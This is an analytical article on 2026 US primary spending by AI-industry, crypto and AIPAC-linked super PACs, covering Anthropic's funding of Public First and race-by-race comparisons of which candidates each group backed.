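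Critics answer that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the network's largest donors. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group critical of big technology companies, does not distinguish between OpenAI and the Brockmans. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together had given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and dark-money groups.

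If Campaign Legal Center means that OpenAI itself gave to a super PAC, its claim contradicts OpenAI's statement. The network's filings support the statement, since four individuals gave nearly all the money. The statement does not mention gifts to 501(c)(4)s, which would not have to appear in any public filing. Still, the critics have a point about influence, whichever account the money came from. A company's president and cofounder helps set its direction and gains if it prospers. OpenAI had also supported the moratorium on state laws. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, often gets credit for devising the crypto industry's political strategy, which Leading the Future adopted.

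Meta, the owner of Facebook, has kept its political money separate by funding its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a committee for California. They work mostly in state elections. State legislators are writing the AI laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override, so a company that doubts Congress will act has good reason to spend on state elections. Meta and Google supplied most of the state-election money that Jenkins counted.

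### The moderates' defense

Moderates consider it normal for an interest group to support candidates who share its views, as labor unions and environmental groups do. They also do not accept that the candidates are controlled by the groups that fund them. Vlasto described the three House members his network endorsed in May as part of a coalition "putting the politics and extremes aside".

The pro-Israel groups can answer the charge that they were imposing outsiders on the party by pointing out that its leaders often preferred the same candidates. In Michigan's Senate primary, UDP began with about $2 million in ads for Representative Haley Stevens, whom Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, also favored. In a California district with a Republican incumbent, the political arm of Democratic Majority for Israel spent $500,000 on Jasmeet Bains, a state legislator with support from national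 Democratic leaders. She lost to Randy Villegas, a progressive. Both examples come from Jewish Insider's June 2026 article *Anti-Israel left takes a page from AIPAC in spending big in primaries*. Progressives would reply that they are running against the party's establishment.

AIPAC's defenders also say the left now uses the same methods. Sara Forman, a Democratic operative and Jewish community activist, told Jewish Insider that AIPAC's opponents "took a page out of the AIPAC playbook". The main example is American Priorities, a pro-Palestinian super PAC run by a former head of independent spending at Justice Democrats. It pledged to spend at least $10 million in 2026 and had raised about $5.4 million by the start of June, mostly from a small network of Arab American donors. It spent more than $1.5 million of that to help Adam Hamawy, a retired Army surgeon, win a crowded primary in New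 Jersey. It also helped Villegas in California and Chris Rabb, a state legislator, in Philadelphia, and both won.

Other progressive groups also had money. Justice Democrats struggled to raise funds in 2024 but recovered, partly because of a large gift from a dark-money group with ties to American Priorities. The two then worked together in New York to support Darializa Avila Chevalier, who was challenging Representative Adriano Espaillat. A new super PAC, Fighting for Michigan, promised a multimillion-dollar campaign for Abdul El-Sayed, Stevens's progressive rival. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which focused on AI, with backing from tech workers, and it had nearly $400,000 at the end of June.

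The charge of inconsistency is fair against some progressives. Justice Democrats asks for donations by attacking opponents who benefit from super PACs, while it accepts money from a group that hides its donors. The charge is not fair against progressives who, like Public Citizen, want to abolish all super PACs. In a few races the pro-Palestinian side matched or outspent its opponents, but UDP had stayed out of the contests that Hamawy, Villegas and Rabb won.

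American Priorities had $1.2 million in hand at the start of June, compared with nearly $95 million for UDP. But the total it had raised by then was about three-quarters of the $7.2 million that Leading the Future had spent supporting Democrats by early July.

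## The case made by Public First and Anthropic

Public First and its best-known donor, Anthropic, share the progressives' fear that the AI industry can punish lawmakers who try to regulate it. They conclude that supporters of regulation need super PACs too. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who cofounded the network, promised in June 2026 that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

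### Why supporters of regulation would have to spend

Most Americans want more rules for AI. Anthropic (2026) cited a poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the technology when it announced its first gift to the network in February. But few people choose a member of Congress based on AI policy, while a handful of companies and investors care intensely about a single bill. A legislator who writes one makes determined enemies and can't count on winning over as many voters. If a super PAC then spends millions attacking that legislator, probably only another outside group can afford to respond.

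The effect on other lawmakers may matter more. Molly White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that a major aim of these super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. Lawmakers who see the sponsor of an AI bill lose may drop their own bills without the industry ever having to attack them. Money on the other side makes such an attack more expensive and less certain to work, so it could reassure lawmakers even if some of the candidates it supports lose.

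Anthropic made a version of this argument in February, writing that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts" and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the network $500,000 for the same reason. In an interview published in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, he said he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can", meaning the industry's political spending, and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him.

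Carson also says the political risk now lies in ignoring public demand for safeguards. If he is right, lawmakers who support safeguards should need little protection. The two claims can both be true only if attack ads work by changing the subject, as the AI groups' ads usually do.

A drawback of this strategy is that each side's spending helps the other raise money. Public First's nonprofit raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time its main candidate, Alex Bores, lost in New York, and its organizers attributed the donations to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Progressives who want to abolish super PACs would see that as a reason to end the spending race. Public First can answer that no such ban was going to apply in 2026, and that holding back would have left only one side running ads.

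### The network and its money

Carson, who represented Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. It has three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which works in Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which works in Republican ones. The third, Public First, buys no ads and passes its money to the other two.

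| Super PAC | Raised by September 30, 2026 | From the nonprofit | From the super PAC Public First | Independent expenditures by December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | | None |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $4.05 million | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.3 million | $7.9 million |

The figures come from FEC data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

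Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. By December 1, the super PACs had reported spending $26.4 million for or against only 16 federal candidates, with at least half of it going to help Bores. This falls far short of supporting every official who backs safeguards, although the figures exclude state races and the nonprofit's own issue ads.

Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which would bring the total to at least $100 million, including $40 million from Anthropic.

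### Which gifts could pay for election ads

In February most people assumed Anthropic's $20 million was for elections. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend it on candidates who support regulation, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) made the same claim in its headline. In its announcement, Anthropic described public education and promoting safeguards, and mentioned no restriction.

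In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections. Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit had previously disclosed this restriction. Anthropic disclosed it only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

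When Anthropic (2026) announced the other $20 million on July 21, it publicly stated the condition and applied it to both gifts. The money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local. If Public First Action kept to the terms, neither gift could have paid for the super PACs' ads.

On May 4, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First, which was free to spend it on campaigns. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists gifts from five other Anthropic employees in June, bringing the total from Anthropic employees to nearly $3.2 million. Axios reported that the super PAC took in $3.4 million that quarter and passed on $3.3 million, all of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Amodei's money therefore almost certainly helped pay for ads in Democratic races. The super PAC filed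 the report on July 15, three weeks after the New York primary.

But individuals paid for only a small part of the advertising. By September 30, the three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million, excluding transfers among themselves. Public First Action gave $24.3 million of that, and named individuals, including employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, gave about $4.3 million. Most of the money for the ads therefore came from donors to the nonprofit whose names are not public. Given the condition, these donors cannot include Anthropic as a company. Carson has said only that they include employees of several rival AI companies.

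Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. That description fits the super PAC Public First if donations from Anthropic's employees are counted as the company's, but it doesn't fit the money that paid for most of the ads.

The condition limits election spending less than it appears to, though, because money is easy to shift between purposes. With $40 million set aside for education and policy work, Public First Action could spend more of its other donations on elections. The gifts may also have raised the amount it could legally spend on elections. Under tax rules, election work cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, and Transformer says people usually take this to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending. On that reading, each dollar of Anthropic's that the nonprofit spends on education lets it spend almost another dollar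 from other donors on elections.

Education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. One of Public First Action's ads said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it might not count as election work under the tax rules. Anthropic's condition is worded broadly enough that it might still rule out such an ad.

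Transformer argued in April that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, because lawmakers believed that a very rich company backed it. It also warned that the network might be a "paper tiger". That warning proved wrong, as the network had spent more than four-fifths as much as Leading the Future by early July.

Public First's secrecy is harder to defend because the network lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. Leading the Future's super PACs name the people who pay for nearly all their ads, while most of Public First's do not. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard in Washington, but progressives object to it.

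Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic also formed AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that may give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each.

### You Can Push Back and Tomorrow Together

Two smaller super PACs made the case for regulation without belonging to Public First. Chris Larsen, of the crypto company Ripple, supplied all but $1,500 of the $3.52 million that one of them, You Can Push Back, had raised by the end of May, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). It paid for ads and spent $350,000 in May on consulting for a field program. Because the group filed monthly, Larsen's name was on record by June 10, before New York voted.

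Tomorrow Together launched in September, after the primaries. Its founders are Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders. They set out to show Democrats that opposing the tech industry wins votes, and Flaherty called their first campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy", according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

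That campaign spent $4 million in four House districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked the Republican incumbents for voting in May 2025 to block state AI laws. Some warned that chatbots could groom children, and others raised data centers, job losses and the end of the world. The ads left out that the moratorium was one part of a budget bill the four had voted for. The group later announced $2.5 million in ads against Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

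The group's own polling found that voters in the four House districts trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. Majorities in all four also said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). A group raising money to run on an issue has an interest in such findings, and people who tell a pollster an issue matters may still vote on something else.

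Tomorrow Together treats AI as a weapon for one party. Public First can't easily do that, since it needs Republican votes for its bills.

### What they ask of candidates

Anthropic's February announcement lists four priorities that Public First Action looks for in the politicians it works with:

- Companies that build the most powerful models should have to be open about how they manage the risks.
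- Congress should pass a strong federal framework, and should not override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards.
- The US should control exports of AI chips to keep its lead over authoritarian rivals.
- Regulation should target the most pressing dangers, which are biological weapons and cyberattacks made with the help of AI.

By July Anthropic was arguing that transparency alone was "insufficient", given how fast the models were improving. It wanted developers of potentially catastrophic models to test them, submit them to outside evaluation and keep them secure. It also wanted governments to be able to impose civil penalties and, ultimately, to slow or block a dangerous model's release.

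Public First and Leading the Future disagree less than their spending suggests. Both networks want federal rules and protection for children online. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". He differs from Leading the Future mainly over how strong the federal rules must be before they override state rules.

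Progressives often worry about different harms. Sanders has called for a full moratorium on new data centers, Common Dreams reports. Nida Allam, Foushee's challenger in North Carolina, proposed a ten-year national halt, to last until rules required recycled water and renewable power. Such measures would limit the local harms of data centers but do little to stop someone from using an existing model to attack a hospital's computers. They would also slow the American build-out of AI, while Anthropic and Public First both want the US to keep its lead.

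They also differ on liability. Some progressives want companies to be liable for harm their models cause, and Tomorrow Together's poll found broad support for that in the four districts it surveyed. Anthropic's July list includes civil penalties, which punish companies for breaking safety rules but do not by themselves compensate people who were harmed. On labor, Stewart speaks of "defending American workers", but none of the four priorities would protect jobs or give workers a say over AI. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by tech workers, campaigns for both safety rules and workers' rights.

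A candidate could support nearly everything on both lists. The clearest conflict is over data centers.

### The objections and the replies

Critics on the right and the left object that Anthropic is funding political efforts to shape its own regulation. David Sacks accused the company of an agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", in a post quoted by 404 Media. A critic quoted in The American Prospect said that Anthropic lacked "clean hands" to attack other AI donors for hiding their motives. White told NPR that the fight between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

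Anthropic replies that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that it wants transparency rules to cover only the developers of the most powerful models. It backed California's SB 53, which requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. This is a good answer to the charge that it wants to burden small competitors. The reply is weaker on other points, because in July the company also asked for measures against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Those measures would directly protect Anthropic's business. But a government power to block dangerous models would apply first to the few companies that make the strongest ones, including Anthropic.

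Moore points to Anthropic's record in California, where in 2024 it lobbied for changes to an AI safety bill that would have held developers liable for harm caused by their models. Anthropic's defenders can say that asking for changes is not the same as opposing regulation, and that its demands for regulation have since grown stricter. They can also contrast it with Leading the Future, which spent millions against Bores over his push for a stronger law in New York. But Anthropic's newer list of demands does not cover liability, so progressives have reason to doubt that the company would support the rule they care about most.

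They also complain that the network has opposed them, chiefly by spending $1.6 million to support Foushee against Allam. Citation Needed's figures, which run to the summer, include no spending on ads against any Democrat, but in a close primary, money for one candidate hurts the other even if no ad attacks them. The better defense is that Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and so has unusual influence over the rules Public First wants, though this is unlikely to persuade anyone who wants a halt to data centers.

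Nearly a third of the super PACs' election spending went to Republican races. Defending Our Values spent about $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz in Texas and $1 million on Representative Celeste Maloy in Utah. The nonprofit Public First Action also backed Senator Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee. In July it began a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

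Stewart answers that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". There is also a practical reason, because an AI law will almost certainly need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. This defense fits Blackburn well, who opposed the attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws. Whether it fits the others depends on what they have committed to. In a comment under Transformer's article on the network's donors, other supporters of AI safety complained that Public First was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. They also thought that entering contested Democratic primaries was turning potential allies on the left against AI safety.

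## Whether the AI, crypto and AIPAC groups back the same candidates

Super PACs must tell the FEC which candidate each ad supports or opposes, so anyone can check race by race whether AI, crypto and AIPAC groups backed the same candidates. The table covers 13 Democratic primaries, including nearly all those that Moore discusses. The sums come from FEC reports, mostly via Moore, Duong, Molly White's Tech Influence Watch and Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), part of a spending tracker. A dash means none of these sources records spending by that group. The sixth column names progressives whose chances the money hurt, through attacks or ads for a rival. Results stop at July 21, when Moore published the claim, so for the two Michigan primaries of August 4 the table shows only whom the groups backed.

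| Primary (2026) | AIPAC-tied groups | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First | Progressive hurt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey 11th, February | $2.3M against Malinowski | – | – | – | None | Mejia |
| North Carolina 4th, March | – | – | – | $1.6M for Foushee | Allam | Foushee |
| Illinois Senate, March | – | $10.4M, nearly all against Stratton | – | – | None | Stratton |
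| Illinois 2nd, March | $4.4M for Miller | $0.8M against Peters | $1.4M for Jackson | – | Peters | Miller |
| Illinois 7th, March | About $5.5M, probably for a rival of Ford | $2.5M against Ford | – | – | Ford (see below) | Ford |
| Illinois 8th, March | $4.0M for Bean, $0.7M against Ahmed | $0.6M for Bean | $1.1M for Bean | – | Ahmed | Bean |
| Illinois 9th, March | About $5.8M for Fine and against Biss, about $1M against Abughazaleh | – | – | – | Abughazaleh | Biss |
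| Texas 18th, May runoff | – | $6.5M for Menefee | – | – | None | Menefee |
| Maryland 5th, June | $5.7M for Boafo | $5.3M for Boafo, $0.3M against two rivals | – | – | Dunn | Boafo |
| New York 12th, June | – | – | $8.2M against Bores | At least $13.2M for Bores | None | Lasher |
| New York 15th, June | – | $1.4M for Torres | $1.1M for Torres | – | None | Torres |
| Michigan Senate, August | Close to $30M for Stevens | – | – | – | El-Sayed | Voted August 4 |
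| Michigan 13th, August | – | At most about $1M, for Thanedar and against McKinney | – | – | McKinney | Voted August 4 |

The Illinois sums for the 9th and 7th districts are estimates. Axios reported that Elect Chicago Women, one of the committees that UDP funded, spent $9.8 million in total. About $4 million of that went to the 8th district, which leaves about $5.8 million for the 9th. Track AIPAC, a critic of the lobby, counted $21.6 million from AIPAC-tied groups across four Illinois House districts, including the 7th (reproduced in Naked Capitalism, 2026). The three committees that UDP funded spent $16.1 million of it in the other three districts, so UDP itself presumably spent most of the remaining $5.5 million in the 7th.

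Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, reports that at least four groups besides Fairshake spent against La Shawn Ford or for his opponents in the 7th district. The sixth column lists Ford as a progressive only because Brown, who covered the results for the Associated Press, calls him one. The other progressives in that column were endorsed by the Working Families Party (WFP), Justice Democrats or the Congressional Progressive Caucus's PAC.

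### Where the interests met

At least two of the three interests (AI, crypto and AIPAC) spent money in five of the 13 primaries. They supported the same candidate in three of the five: Illinois's 8th district, Maryland's 5th and New York's 15th. In Illinois's 7th, the crypto and AIPAC-tied groups probably both opposed Ford, who won. In Illinois's 2nd, the groups backed different candidates. New York's 12th is not among the five because AI donors supplied the money on both sides.

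An endorsed progressive lost in three of the five races. The interests had agreed on whom to support in only two of those, Illinois's 8th and Maryland's 5th. The other endorsed progressives who lost by July 21 were Nida Allam in North Carolina and Kat Abughazaleh in Illinois's 9th, and each faced only one of the three interests.

Agreement in four races out of five sounds like a pattern, but five races are very few. Two groups that each tossed a coin between two leading candidates would agree at least four times in five about 19% of the time. (The fields were larger than two, which makes agreement by chance less likely.)

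Each interest spent the most in races where the others spent little or nothing. AIPAC spent more on the Michigan Senate primary than on any previous race, and neither AI network spent there. Crypto's largest Democratic primary was the Illinois Senate race, followed by Texas's 18th district, and the AI and AIPAC-tied groups stayed out of both. The AI networks' largest race was New York's 12th, where they opposed each other. Maryland's 5th was the only race in which two of the interests each put more than $5 million behind the same candidate.

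### Agreement in Illinois's 8th district and Maryland's 5th

The race in Illinois's 8th district best supports Moore's claim. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi gave up the seat to run for the Senate, and eight Democrats entered the primary. One of them, Melissa Bean, held the seat from 2005 to 2011 as a member of the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of conservative House Democrats, and then spent more than a decade in banking, according to The American Prospect (2026). Her main rival, Junaid Ahmed, was a tech entrepreneur who campaigned on ending military aid to Israel.

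Tech Influence Watch's *IL H 08* shows that the two campaigns raised similar amounts, $1.76 million for Bean and $1.6 million for Ahmed. Outside groups then spent $6.62 million supporting Bean and $664,000 attacking Ahmed, against $109,000 supporting Ahmed and about $60,000 attacking Bean. This spending favored Bean by 43 to 1, the same ratio as Moore's. The AIPAC-tied, AI and crypto groups supplied about 87% of the money on Bean's side. AIPAC-tied committees supplied nearly two-thirds of that side's total, Think Big about a sixth, and Protect Progress less than a tenth.

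Each group had its own reason to prefer Bean. AIPAC, which congratulated her on the win, wanted to stop a rival candidate who accused the United States of taking part in genocide in Gaza. Moore recalls that in 2009 Bean proposed amendments to weaken the states' power to regulate banks. Leading the Future, the AI group, wants Congress to weaken state AI laws in much the same way, so it could have picked her from her record without consulting anyone. That record and her past as a banker also made her a natural choice for the crypto industry, which wants a light-touch federal regulator.

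Their messages differed too. Duong notes that Think Big's ads praised Bean's vote for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Chicago Progressive Partnership, one of the AIPAC-tied committees, attacked Ahmed from the left. Its ad focused on his personal wealth, an old investment in Tesla and consulting work for fossil fuel companies, according to an Axios story quoted by Naked Capitalism.

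Public First took no part in the Illinois races. Transformer's *Illinois* records AI money in only two of them, all from Think Big. Only Leading the Future's side spent to lower Ahmed's chances, and only Public First's side spent to lower Allam's. This contradicts the claim by Andrabi of Justice Democrats in The Nation (2026) that the AI companies "are all opposing candidates" such as Allam and Ahmed.

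In Maryland's 5th district, the crypto and AIPAC groups both backed Adrian Boafo, a state delegate. The retiring representative, former House majority leader Steny Hoyer, endorsed Boafo, who had once worked for him. AIPAC's super PAC, UDP, spent more than $5.7 million for Boafo. Protect Progress, a crypto super PAC, spent $5.26 million for him, $172,000 against Harry Dunn and $98,000 against Quincy Bareebe, according to Tech Influence Watch. Dunn, a former Capitol Police officer endorsed by the WFP, finished third.

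Again, the candidate had done something for both the crypto and AIPAC groups. Boafo had introduced a state bill to shield crypto from regulation, and he had written that he would strengthen the alliance with Israel. Dunn's website also promised to improve that alliance, and to "stand up for Palestinian civilians". UDP had nonetheless spent millions on one of his opponents in his previous primary as well. Neither AI network spent in the district, so at most the crypto and AIPAC groups were working together. The party's elder statesman there supported their candidate too.

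### One network in North Carolina

Moore also lists North Carolina's 4th district, where Representative Valerie Foushee beat Allam, a Durham County commissioner whom Justice Democrats had endorsed. Of the four groups in the table, only Public First spent money there.

The American Prospect reported before the vote that Foushee was about a million dollars behind in spending when Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, put in nearly $700,000 late in the race to support her. The PAC had spent $1.62 million by the end. Foushee won by one percentage point, or 1,171 votes.

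The evidence linking AIPAC to this race is weak. A committee called Article One PAC spent $600,000 on Foushee's side, and Moore traces it through FEC records to another committee funded by Robert Granieri, a billionaire who also gives to UDP. The American Prospect said that a mysterious PAC, probably the same one, had spent $250,000 for Foushee and had ties to the Democratic leadership. Both accounts may be accurate. But one shared donor doesn't show that AIPAC chose this race, since a UDP donor can also give to other causes, and UDP was spending under its own name elsewhere.

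Foushee and Allam did disagree on policy, but about data centers rather than AI safety. Plans for a data center outside Raleigh had become a contentious issue in the campaign, and Foushee, unlike Allam, wanted to leave such decisions to local officials. Public First had a reason to support Foushee regardless of her opponent, because she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and leads the AI task force of the New Democrat Coalition, a business-friendly caucus.

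Public First's other spending in Democratic races shows no campaign against progressives. Apart from Foushee and Bores, Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Colin Allred, Bob Brooks and Brian Poindexter, with less than $600,000 each, and it reported no spending against any Democrat. Its support for Foushee may well have kept a progressive from winning a seat. But Public First's network opposes the preemption that Think Big was set up to win, so counting Foushee's race and Illinois's 8th together as "AI money" combines two groups that wanted opposite things from Congress.

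### A split in Illinois's 2nd district

Representative Robin Kelly left this seat, which includes part of Chicago's South Side, to run for the Senate. The leading candidates to replace her were Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner; Jesse Jackson Jr., who resigned from the seat in 2012 and later went to prison for misusing campaign money; and Robert Peters, a state senator endorsed by the Working Families Party.

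Think Big backed Jackson. Its first report on the race (FEC, 2026) shows two purchases of digital advertising on February 13, one for Jackson and one for Bean in the 8th district, at $555,568.06 each. Think Big eventually spent $1.43 million on Jackson, more than on any other Democrat it supported.

The AIPAC-tied groups backed Miller. Affordable Chicago Now, one of the committees UDP funded, spent nearly $4.4 million on her, about three times what Think Big spent on Jackson. The ads were running by February, when Jewish Insider (2026) reported widespread rumors of a connection to UDP. The same month, The American Prospect wrote that the AI money was "going up directly against AIPAC". Both camps kept spending on opposing candidates for weeks afterward, though either could have withdrawn.

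Public First nearly became the fourth group involved in the race. On Friday, March 6, its Jobs and Democracy PAC filed notice of $1 million in advertising against Jackson. His family was holding a memorial service that day for his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, and the Congressional Black Caucus criticized the timing. By Sunday the PAC had canceled the spending in a new filing, according to a news story, *Bobby Rush's voice gets AI boost in Jesse Jackson Jr. campaign ad* (2026).

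Brown's article on the results still says that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against Jackson, which is almost certainly a mistake based on the first filing. Transformer's *IL House District 02 Primary* shows no AI money against Jackson, and he is not on the PAC's list of candidates for the year. Still, the episode shows that the two AI networks were ready to oppose each other in a second district.

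Fairshake spent $817,000 against Peters, who had voted in the state senate to regulate crypto. It did not support anyone in the race. According to Semafor, Peters had also called Israel's war in Gaza a genocide, supported Bernie Sanders in two campaigns and joined the Democratic Socialists of America. Fairshake's mailer instead attacked him for taking "nearly $140,000" in corporate money.

Miller won. Jackson came second and Peters third, with 12%, according to Illinois Public Media's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?*

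In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White argues that crypto and AI money worked together in this race. In her account, AI money supported one candidate while crypto money attacked that candidate's opponent, which served the same end and hid how much tech money was involved. This is possible, but the vote doesn't fit it well. Miller was the candidate standing between Jackson and the nomination, and Fairshake didn't attack her. Weakening Peters could have helped Miller as easily as Jackson. Fairshake may have thought in February that Peters was the stronger rival, but his vote for crypto regulation is enough to explain the attack, even if Fairshake had no plan to elect Jackson.

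Whatever Fairshake intended, the outside spending hurt Peters, a progressive. He had less than $500,000 in outside support and faced both a direct attack and $4.4 million in spending for Miller. The groups that hurt him did not agree on who should win the seat.

### Whom the groups attacked

If the groups aimed to defeat progressives as such, they would have attacked progressives even where doing so worked against their own causes. In several races, opposing the progressive did conflict with a group's own cause.

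In New Jersey's 11th district, UDP attacked Tom Malinowski, a moderate supporter of Israel who was open to conditions on military aid. Analilia Mejia, who calls Israel's actions in Gaza a genocide, won the primary. UDP's decision to begin with this race suggests that keeping progressives out of Congress was not its main goal.

UDP's committees took the same risk a month later in Illinois's 9th district, where they backed Laura Fine, a state senator. The two front-runners were Daniel Biss, the mayor of Evanston, whom the magazine Jewish Currents calls a liberal Zionist, and Abughazaleh, a former journalist who opposes all weapons sales to Israel. Elect Chicago Women spent $1.4 million attacking Biss. Abughazaleh then seemed to gain ground, and Chicago Progressive Partnership spent about $1 million attacking her in the last weeks. It also ran an upbeat ad for Bushra Amiwala, a long-shot progressive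 and fierce critic of Israel. Amiwala said the ad disgusted her, and Abughazaleh and Biss each thought it was meant to draw votes away from them.

Political observers told Jewish Currents, which Naked Capitalism quotes, that AIPAC was targeting the front-runners in each district. They added that liberals increasingly favor conditions on aid to Israel, which AIPAC will not accept. That explains AIPAC's opposition to Malinowski and Biss, as well as UDP's spending against Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican.

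The crypto groups targeted candidates who had opposed the industry. Ford and Peters had both voted for state crypto rules. Juliana Stratton, the Illinois lieutenant governor, had an "F" from Stand With Crypto, the advocacy group that Coinbase formed, and Fairshake spent about $10 million against her in the Senate primary. ArcaMax reports that she had support from a super PAC with staff from Governor JB Pritzker's political operation and $5 million of his money. Brown writes that the crypto groups spent "millions more" supporting her two rivals, but Duong's total for the race is $10.4 million, which leaves at most about $400,000 for that support.

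Two sitting Democratic House members, Al Green and Christian Menefee, ran against each other in Texas's 18th district. Green had voted against the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Moore notes that Menefee's campaign website used the crypto industry's language about "innovation". Protect Progress had spent $4.95 million on the runoff alone by late May, according to its FEC (2026) filing, and its $6.5 million for the whole contest was nearly all the outside money. Green differed from Menefee far more clearly on crypto policy than in how far left he was. Duong mentions many observers who thought Menefee was the likely winner from the start.

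The race in New York's 10th district is hard to explain on either reading. Representative Dan Goldman had voted for the crypto industry's main bill, and Protect Progress had spent more than $150,000 on him in the previous cycle. His challenger, Brad Lander, was a crypto critic. Duong writes that Fairshake seemed poised to step in, but it never did, and Goldman lost. If Fairshake wanted to defeat every progressive critic of crypto, Lander was an obvious target. It may have stayed out because it expected to lose.

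Leading the Future fits the charge least. By December, Think Big had spent $10.6 million supporting 16 Democrats, 11 of them sitting House members, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). It spent money against only one Democrat, Bores, over his AI safety bill. Its support for Bean hurt Ahmed, but it ran no ads against Ahmed.

The crypto and AI groups also backed a friendly incumbent in New York's 15th District, Representative Ritchie Torres, who cofounded the Congressional Crypto Caucus. Together they spent $2.83 million on his primary, according to White's *Election results*. That total includes roughly $300,000 from Fellowship PAC, a crypto group outside Fairshake's network. Torres defeated two challengers, Michael Blake and Jose Vega.

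The August primaries in Michigan seem to fit the progressives' account better. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that AIPAC and its affiliates had spent close to $30 million by mid-July to help Representative Haley Stevens defeat Abdul El-Sayed, a physician endorsed by the WFP. News From The States (2026) reported that UDP alone had spent more than $24 million by late July.

Estimates of Stevens's advantage vary with what they count. Axios' *Stevens' 12-to-1 Michigan spending advantage over El-Sayed* (2026) compares outside groups' television spending in the last five weeks, $26.9 million for Stevens and $2.1 million for El-Sayed. Moore's ratio of 23 to 1 covers all outside spending up to July, including $14.6 million from A Stronger Michigan, a group whose donors were unknown. Another group, the Center for Democratic Priorities, bought $5 million in television ads for Stevens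 in May, according to The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026).

No other interest group spent as much against a single progressive in the 2026 primaries. The AI networks did not join this effort, although Think Big spent about $295,000 on another Michigan Democrat, Jeremy Moss. Tech Influence Watch's *Michigan* shows that the crypto groups had spent only about $1 million in the state by July, across two races. One was the House primary in the 13th district, where Protect Progress supported Representative Shri Thanedar and opposed Donavan McKinney, a Justice Democrats candidate, according to the crypto exchange LCX. Protect Progress had already spent about $1 million on Thanedar in 2024, so it was continuing its support for him as much as it was starting a new attack on the left.

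On the whole, Public Citizen's view that such groups oppose whoever threatens their backers fits the targets better than the claim that they set out to defeat progressives. In practice the two overlap, because progressives are more likely than other Democrats to want conditions on aid to Israel, tighter crypto rules and limits on data centers. Three groups that each choose targets based on one of these issues will oppose many progressives, and a candidate who holds all three positions, as Ahmed and Peters roughly did, can expect opposition from several of them.

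### Planning, common backers or separate choices

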